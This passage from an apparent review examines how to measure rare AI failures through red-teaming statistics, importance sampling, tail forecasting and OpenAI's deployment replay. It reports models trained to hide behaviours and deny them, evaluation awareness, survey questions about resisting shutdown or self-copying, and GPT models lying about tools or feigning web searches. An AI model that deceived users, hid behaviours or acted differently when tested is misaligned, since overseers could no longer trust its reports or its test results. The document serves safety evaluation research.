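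The experimenters also varied how broadly the instructions defined the target. Against GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the target was physical harm in general and 5.3% when it was one specific deadly harm. A developer who had used only the narrow instructions would have thought the model safer. As Feffer and colleagues argue, an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions didn't cover, so a clean result should be published with the instructions.

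### What an attack success rate leaves out

Red teams often report an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful goals that they achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing these rates can be misleading. One earlier study reported a rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an established one. But it collected 392 responses to each request with the new method and graded the most promising one, while it collected only one response with the established method. If a model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 responses will be harmful.

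Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and put each to an older Llama model 50 times, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Some of these requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, would have harmed nobody if answered.

A rate based on single responses is closer to what an ordinary user would experience, and a rate based on many attempts is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. The two rates can differ greatly when the harm is rare. If a request produces a harmful response once in 10,000 times on average, a user who asks once has a 0.01% chance of getting one, but an attacker who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

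Grading errors can make systems that fail equally often look different. In an example from the same work, two systems fail on half of all attacks, and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly. It mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones more often with one system than with the other, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming that only aims to prove that a failure exists, since one real example is enough for that.

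### How much a clean result should change a tester's mind

Kaur, whose upper bounds for clean results came up earlier, also calculates how strongly such a result favours safety. The calculation uses the same likelihood ratio as Wald's test to compare an unsafe model with harm rate p_u and an acceptable model with a lower rate p_s. After n trials without harm, the ratio is:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

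A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it strongly favours the acceptable model. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77. A developer who initially thought the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should still put the chance that it is unsafe at 44%.

To find how many trials would be convincing, the developer chooses a threshold τ for the ratio and solves for n:

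n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

The table shows the clean trials needed when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one.

| Unsafe harm rate | To halve the odds that the model is unsafe | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

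Kaur derives the threshold, τ, from the harm each possible mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe were O before the test, τ should be 1/(L × O). With L at 100 and even odds, τ is 0.01, and the developer needs the number of trials in the last column. If the chance that the model was unsafe were 10% before the test instead, the developer would need about half as many.

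Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest change in the odds it can produce within its budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if the unsafe rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

That advice is too general, because the boundary depends on how many prompts testers run. With ten million prompts it would be 1.4 in ten million, and a company that serves billions of messages a week could afford the computing. Writing ten million prompts different enough to count as independent trials would be much harder.

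### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, four of which appear below.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of detecting a fall in harm rate from 1% to 0.5% | Chance that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 shows no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 15% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 19% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 23% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59% | 12% |

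None of the eight suites had the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. They are better at ruling out a failure rate of 1%, which takes 299 trials without a failure for 95% confidence. Seven of the eight suites are larger than that, but all are far too small to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

These figures depend only on the number of prompts, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and did not run the suites. Two of the suites do not measure harmful answers. XSTest uses safe requests to test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. Kaur included them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of safety claim.

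Kaur also compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That makes them a poor sample of ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### When one harm outweighs a clean result

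If one of the n trials is harmful, the likelihood ratio becomes:

Λ₁ = (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, and each bit doubles or halves the odds. The table compares the two results for 520 prompts, where the acceptable rate is again half the unsafe rate.

| Unsafe harm rate | No harms | One harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits for safety | 2.77 bits for safety |
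| 1 in 200 | 1.88 bits for safety | 0.88 bits for safety |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 bits for safety | 0.63 bits against |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 bits for safety | 0.96 bits against |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits for safety | 0.996 bits against |

A clean result and a single harm are equally strong evidence when an unsafe model's rate of harm is about one in 750. Below that rate, a single harm is stronger evidence, and at one in 100,000 it is about 266 times as strong. Above it, Kaur describes the clean result as stronger, which is correct but easy to misread because a single harm can also be evidence of safety. At a rate of one in 100, for example, an unsafe model would be expected to cause about five harms in 520 trials, so seeing only one suggests the model is safe. A single harm counts against the model, but less strongly than a clean result counts in its favor, only when the unsafe rate is between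 about one in 750 and one in 375.

Here, observing a single rare harm at most doubles the odds that the system is unsafe (one bit of evidence), because the unsafe rate is only twice the acceptable one. If the acceptable rate were one hundredth of the unsafe rate, a single harm could multiply those odds by nearly 100.

For the gravest harms, a developer may care less about how often the model produces a harmful output than about whether it can produce one at all. A harmful output that testers can reproduce is almost conclusive evidence that it can. If their procedure wrongly reports success 1% of the time, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100. Finding no harmful output barely changes those odds, because a model that rarely shows the ability would probably pass too.

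### Attack campaigns

Skilled red teamers learn from each response and adjust their next attempt, so their prompts are not independent trials. Kaur treats the whole campaign as one trial. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then gives this many bits of evidence for safety:

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

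If a red-teaming campaign has a 0.9 probability of finding harm in an unsafe model (q₁) and a 0.1 probability of finding it in an acceptable one (q₀), a campaign that finds no harm provides 3.17 bits of evidence and cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the harm rates per fixed prompt were 0.001 for an unsafe model and 0.0005 for an acceptable one, getting the same evidence would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response.

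Suppose a red team has a 0.9 chance of succeeding against an unsafe model. If it has the same chance against a model that is safe enough to release, a failed campaign gives no evidence about which kind of model was tested. If its chance against the safe model is 0.85, a failed campaign gives 0.58 bits of evidence that the model is safe enough. To judge how much evidence a clean result gives, the developer therefore has to know how often the same team succeeds against models that are safe enough to release, as well as against unsafe ones.

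A harm rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. In HackerOne's contest, for example, 300,000 interactions amount to at most 339 independent campaigns, and fewer if participants shared ideas or worked together. Dividing one universal jailbreak by 300,000 would therefore give a meaningless harm rate.

Campaigns also have to be independent of each other. If they were, five failed campaigns, each with a 0.9 chance of success against an unsafe model and 0.1 against a safe one, would give 15.85 bits, enough to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 59,000. But if 5% of unsafe models had a weakness that this team's methods could never reach, and the team's average success rate against unsafe models were still 90%, five failures would give only about 3.6 bits, hardly more than a single failure gives. A different team with different methods would add much more than a sixth attempt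 by the same team. Evaluation awareness could undermine every team's results if the model recognised all of them as testers and behaved well.

The values 0.9 and 0.1 are Kaur's illustrations, and a real red team would have to measure its own values. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the failure. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against these models.

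Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come close to this measurement in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny having them. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. The same tool reached 83–87% with models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but it helped far less with models that had learned from example conversations. The estimate of q₁ therefore depends on how the developer built the control, and accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

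Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure q₀, the false-alarm rate. In each run the investigator made ten guesses, and a grader that had the answer checked whether any was right. An investigator would also make ten guesses about a harmless model, and in a real audit nobody would have the answer to check them against. Even if the best tool never raised a false alarm, a failed run with it would give only 1.25 bits of evidence for safety.

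### Anthropic's automated system against its bug bounties

The best recent comparison of people and machines comes from Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, included developing a red-teaming method that outperformed the combined efforts of hundreds of bounty participants. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this goal.

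Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, the company ran bounties against classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. It then compared the submissions with the results of an automated system on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, 24 combinations in all. The system matched the best human submission in one combination and beat it in the other 23. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

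The result is unlikely to be due to luck. The system was ahead on all eight questions, which would happen about once in 256 such comparisons if people and the system were equally good. This calculation counts questions because each one appears three times, so the combinations are not independent. But Anthropic made the overall judgement itself, and the result covers only one kind of harm. It also compares the two searches without measuring how often either would succeed against an acceptable classifier, so it does not provide Kaur's q₀.

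Speed matters for staged testing because a developer that updates its system every month cannot wait for a two-month bounty each time, but it can run a two-day automated campaign on every version. Repeated runs of one automated red-teaming system may share blind spots, so bounties are still worth running to cover approaches that it does not try. A bounty in which nobody finds anything is now weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because a better search is available.

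### What to do with a finding

When a red team finds a failure, the developer should first try to reproduce it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often each weakness recurs in independent trials and has experts check a sample of findings for false positives. Both checks are needed because a model can reliably repeat an answer that a grader has wrongly labeled harmful. A failure that does not recur in 100 attempts may still be real. If the original transcript is sound, those attempts show only that the input probably causes harm less than 3% of the time.

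The next step is to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter the failure. Suppose 40 in a million past conversations contain a similar request and the model fails on 5% of them. That is two harms per million conversations, or 20 a day for a system with ten million daily conversations. Attackers who learn of the weakness could cause far more, so a low estimate alone does not justify leaving a severe failure unfixed.

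Developers should also check whether their monitoring detected the red team's attacks. Testing this is one aim of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. If monitoring missed an attack, other people could have used it without triggering an alert.

Outsiders who report a failure have little influence over what happens next. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the experience of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers. The companies listen, but they dispute a finding's severity, set their own timetable for a repair and do not promise to act. A developer could avoid some of these disputes by publishing in advance how it rates severity and how quickly it will repair failures at each level.

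A repair should cover the whole class of failure. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that, after one finding by government testers, the company restructured its safeguards to remove the underlying weakness instead of blocking one attack. Anthropic took a similar approach in its October 2024 plan for stronger safeguards, which was to retrain its classifiers quickly when someone discovered a new jailbreak and test them on the new pattern and on realistic situations.

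The final test of a repair needs cases that the developer did not use to make it. A model can learn to refuse the exact requests in a red team's report and still fail on slightly different ones. The new cases should also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to check that the model does not now refuse them. Retesting the original request once is nearly useless, because a request that causes harm 5% of the time will pass a single retest 95% of the time even without a repair.

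In the example above, if 300 new cases produced no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers to this kind of request would be about 1%. Only 40 in a million conversations contain such a request, so these requests would cause harm in at most about one conversation in 2.5 million. Establishing that bound from ordinary traffic would take about 7.5 million conversations. The estimate from new cases holds only if they resemble what users write and the count of 40 in a million is right, and it gives no bound for any other kind of request.

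## Estimating probabilities too small to count

A tester can measure a small probability directly by sampling many outputs and counting the harmful ones. If the probability is p and the tester takes n independent samples, the typical error, as a share of p, is about:

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

If each output has probability p of being harmful, n samples contain np harmful outputs on average. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 harmful outputs, which means a million samples if p is one in 10,000 and ten million if p is one in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at most one in 10,000 takes only about 30,000 samples, provided none of them is harmful.

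Two methods can produce estimates from far fewer samples. Importance sampling makes harmful outputs more common during the test and then corrects for the change. Extreme-value forecasting measures how close test inputs come to causing harm and extrapolates from the closest ones.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A harm rate of one in 10,000 could mean that one query in 10,000 is of a kind that always gets a harmful answer, or that every query gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose a tester picks 100 queries at random and samples 10,000 answers to each, a million in all. If every query carries the same small risk, about 100 answers will be harmful. If the risk comes from one kind of query, there is a 99% chance that the tester picked none of that kind and will see a million harmless answers.

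A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled answer to it will be harmful. A tester needs to know how this probability varies across queries.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found failures that depended heavily on the input. They tested three fairly small models on school mathematics problems, making about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers. In three examples, each with a different model and problem, 81% to 86% of the failures involved a single value. One model kept making mistakes when a problem contained the fraction 2/7. The method was bound to favour failures of this kind because it took a majority vote over repeated answers, which removes many random slips.

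Outputs can also be rare for a given input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. They first took one answer per query, built from the model's most likely choice at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
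|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tied at 1.6% on single answers differed by ten percentage points after repeated sampling. Grading mistakes may account for some of the rise under repeated sampling, since one false report in 10,000 answers is enough to add a query to the last column.

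### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling requires a second model, deliberately shifted so that it gives harmful answers more often. The tester samples from the shifted model and gives each harmful answer a weight that reflects how much more common the shift made it:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summing over i from 1 to k

The k answers x₁ to xₖ come from the shifted model. The value h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. Answer x has probability p(x) under the original model and q(x) under the shifted model. If the shift makes an answer 2,000 times as likely, for example, that answer gets a weight of 1/2,000.

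Suppose the shifted model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and every harmful answer has a weight of 0.0005. The original model's probability of harm is then 0.2 × 0.0005, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples from the shifted model, the tester expects 100 harmful answers, give or take about nine, so the estimate has a typical error of about 9%. Sampling the original model directly would require 1.25 million answers for the same precision.

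Real weights are unequal, which can make an estimate much less accurate than its calculated error suggests. For example, the same one-in-10,000 probability might come equally from two kinds of harm. The shifted model produces the first kind in 20% of its answers, each with a weight of 0.00025, and the second in only one answer in 1,000, with a weight of 0.05. A test of 500 samples has a 61% chance of missing the second kind. If it does, the estimate will be about one in 20,000, half the true value, but the usual calculation will still give an error of about 9%. Other runs would overestimate the probability enough to make the average correct, but a tester normally does only one run.

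If the shifted model could never produce the second kind of harm, the estimate would be half the true value even with a billion samples. The formula is therefore valid only if the shifted model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues meet this condition by blending the shifted model with the original. But as the example shows, a possible answer can still be too unlikely to appear in the test.

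### What the method has achieved

Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched direct estimates from 10,000 answers per query while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method also worked on harmless questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where such answers were rarest.

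The comparison is convincing for probabilities of about one in 1,000 or more, where 10,000 direct samples contain at least ten harmful answers on average. At one in 10,000, they contain only one on average, so the direct estimate is too rough to confirm the other estimate. Angell and colleagues also excluded queries with no harmful answers from part of the comparison. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could check.

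Their estimates also changed greatly with the wording of a query. They had another model write 25 versions of each of 309 queries, without trying to trick the model under test. Qwen2.5-7B's estimated elicitation probability was zero for one query but 14% for a close rewording. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. In a subset of queries, with 100 answers sampled for each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original queries, and to 61% when each was replaced by its most dangerous rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore of little use for judging the risk from everyone who might ask the same thing.

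Calculating the weights requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers lack but developers have. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason before replying. In a long conversation, the weights of successive replies multiply, so the combined weights could become very unequal. The method also works by causing many failures, which matters little when a grader reads text in a laboratory but could be dangerous if the shifted model were an agent with access to real systems.

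*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies rare outputs with another method, which moves step by step through possible texts towards unusual ones. Its experiments mainly concern the readability of stories written by a small model, so they provide less evidence about harm.

### Making rare inputs more common

The same formula works for inputs if x stands for a query instead of an answer. In an early test of this approach, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random strings of text to three tiny models and estimated how often each would choose a particular word or word fragment next. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton could check their estimates against these probabilities because the models were small enough to run on more than four billion strings.

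Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat direct sampling. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the output, which can be practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input beyond practical reversal. Nobody could find an input that gave a chosen result, though the probability of that result would be easy to calculate.

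Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searches over inputs often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. They argue that the best method depends on whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. Their own method generally did better when the two counted about equally, but an older method could win when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer testing for a grave harm should probably prefer a method that errs toward overestimating. It should also treat an estimate of zero as a failed search, because such an estimate doesn't put an upper bound on the probability, as direct sampling that finds no harmful outputs does.

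Importance sampling over inputs can greatly reduce the number of runs needed when the tester knows how likely each input is. Kim and colleagues used it to measure error rates on mathematics problems with up to 156 times fewer runs than direct sampling, and could distinguish a model with an error rate of 0.025% from one with a rate of 0.061%. They knew each problem's probability because they had written the rules that generated the problems. Nobody knows the probability that a real user will type a particular paragraph, so a tester cannot calculate exact weights for ordinary conversations.

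*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) avoids weights by splitting a rare event into more common steps. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a reply of over 1,000 words, one in ten of those produces a reply of over 2,000, and two further steps also have a one-in-ten chance each. The probability of reaching the last step is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, but the tester only has to measure chances of one in ten. At each step, the tester makes small changes to the prompts that produced the longest replies and keeps the variations whose replies stay above the current threshold.

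This method needs no access to the model's internals. Eshra and colleagues used it to study runaway and repetitive replies in open models, and runaway replies in two commercial models. The method does need a scale that measures how close an output is to the harm. Length works for runaway replies, but for other harms a model may go from a safe answer to a dangerous one with nothing in between. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

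### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

Jones and colleagues developed a method for forecasting risk from a sample of ordinary size. A test may produce no harmful answers but still include queries that have a one in a million or one in 10,000 chance of producing one. The highest of these elicitation probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

The method can forecast several quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once:

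aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk can be very different. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query elicits the behaviour, is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%.

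To make a forecast, the tester converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher risk. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

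The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The tester then forecasts the worst of n queries by extending the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000. Ten times as many queries reduced the exponent's size by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase reduces it by a third of its previous value.

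| Number of queries | Size of the exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% (forecast) |

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the highest value among 1,000 queries had been one in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 0.03%, some fifty times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the result steadier, but a few unusual queries can still shift the fitted line.

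### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 100,000 machine-written queries on each of 19 subjects. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling and grading answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared their method with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries strongly influence its forecast for extreme ones.

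In other tests, the researchers wrote 100,000 different sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What was forecast | Straight-line fit to the tail | Log-normal fit |
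|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous requests | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, multiple-choice questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, multiple-choice questions | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The straight-line fit was better in every row, but an error of 1.7 still means the estimate is off by a factor of about 50. The straight-line fit underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous requests 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

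Jones and colleagues report that 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the truth. The figure is 72% for worst-query forecasts across all the test sizes, including those from only 100 queries. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describes the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. A large relative error could still matter to a company that handles billions of queries.

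Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that is closer to what a developer needs, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking them for useful harmful content. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. When the highest elicitation probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. The test took more than a million answers, and they suggest importance sampling as one way to reduce that number.

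Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for 7,725 reworded queries, then used 30% of the queries to predict the worst-case risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so nearly every question had versions in both groups. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar questions than for new questions.

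All these forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion would cover six, and the line would have to stay straight the whole way.

### When the test lacks a kind of query

An independent test gave worse results. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the straight-line method to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

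The machine-written queries in the earlier study may have been easier to forecast because they were more alike. Real prompts include unusual kinds that a small sample can miss. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of a kind that gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these, in which case its highest scores come only from other queries. A line fitted to those scores would not account for the dangerous kind, even if it fitted them well. Ten million real queries would include about 100 of the dangerous kind, which would produce about 50 harmful answers.

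The forecasts can also be too high. In a separate analysis of one model on a larger set of flagged prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average and forecasts from 25,000 were too high. A developer therefore cannot correct the method by always adding the same margin.

To fix this, they train the model further so that its highest risk scores follow the line, which makes the forecast more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. Earlier training runs on those prompts had damaged the models so badly that most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. The forecasts had improved anyway, so a developer using this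 method needs to check the model with measurements not used in the training.

Neither importance sampling nor forecasting covers inputs outside the distribution the tester sampled from. Importance sampling can precisely estimate the risk of a fixed query, but the estimate gives no information about untested queries. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and real queries come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and people may find new uses for it. Sampling queries from past conversations makes the assumption more plausible, but future users may try things that past users did not.

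Comparing the two sets of queries as a whole does not rule out a problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures while their highest risk scores differ by any chosen amount. Their construction changes only about two in every N queries, which hardly affects the average but can determine the highest risk score among N queries.

A developer can allow for a limited difference between test queries and real ones. If real queries are at most ten times as likely as test queries to exceed any high risk score, the developer can make the forecast for ten times as many queries as it expects. In the worked example, a developer expecting 10,000 queries would use the forecast for 100,000 and plan for a worst-query risk of 1.7% instead of 0.2%. This adjustment does not guarantee an upper bound, and the factor of ten is an assumption. If the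 test distribution completely excludes a dangerous kind of query that users will send, no factor is large enough.

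## Predicting failure rates by replaying past conversations

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can use millions of past conversations to see what users are likely to ask. OpenAI replays some of its users' conversations with a new model before releasing it, a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, and Williams and colleagues report how accurate its forecasts were. The method has five steps.

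1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the graders' instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
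5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The last step is unusual and valuable because it tests a prediction about real use, such as 12 harmful replies per 100,000, which a score on a conventional test set doesn't provide.

Replay can test the new model's reply to the fiftieth message of a long conversation, but the older model wrote all the earlier replies. As in silent mode, replay also doesn't show how the user would have responded to the new reply, and that response can reveal a failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro, ran it and lost all their data. The fault became clear only when the user complained. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates,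 but their graders judged only the final reply.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tools. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts do not cover them.

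The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The median error was a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour really occurred ten times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. OpenAI acknowledges that the largest errors can be roughly ten times greater.

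Williams and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts correctly predicted that a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This test covers nine kinds of forbidden content, so three releases give 27 comparisons.

| Real change in the rate | Comparisons | Replay predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
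|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

A developer can't know before release which changes will be large, so 74% is a better guide to how often replay will be right than the top row, which OpenAI emphasises because large changes matter most. The gap in the top row also comes from only two kinds of content, extremism and help with violent crime. None of the models had produced extremist content in response to the difficult prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong all three times. This is a real weakness of the prompts, but a narrow basis for a general comparison.

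### When assuming no change works as well

The results did not support the study's main registered hypothesis, that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. Replay did better for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two times in three.

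The score penalises a forecast p, when the observed rate is r, by:

penalty = −r × ln p − (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)

Because r multiplies the main term, common misbehaviours dominate the average. In 322 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 made claims that its own reasoning indicated were false. Replay had forecast 127, which was further off than GPT-5.2's rate of 268. This error affected the average about 70 times as much as replay's small success in forecasting extremist content, which occurred about five times in 100,000. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well replay predicts rare harms.

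Replay predicted failure rates more accurately than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, though chance alone would produce at least 8 successes out of 11 about one time in nine.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its comparisons. It had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and it had miscalculated the estimates from the difficult prompts. Correcting these raised the p-value against the assumption of no change from 0.20 to 0.66, and the p-value against the difficult prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. The forecasts made before the release had not clearly beaten either alternative, with p-values of 0.64 and 0.13. Williams and colleagues published all these versions, which makes the study more useful than a cleaner-looking result would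 have been.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 did it 11 times in 100,000 replies. Replay forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and more than three times the rate for GPT-5.2.

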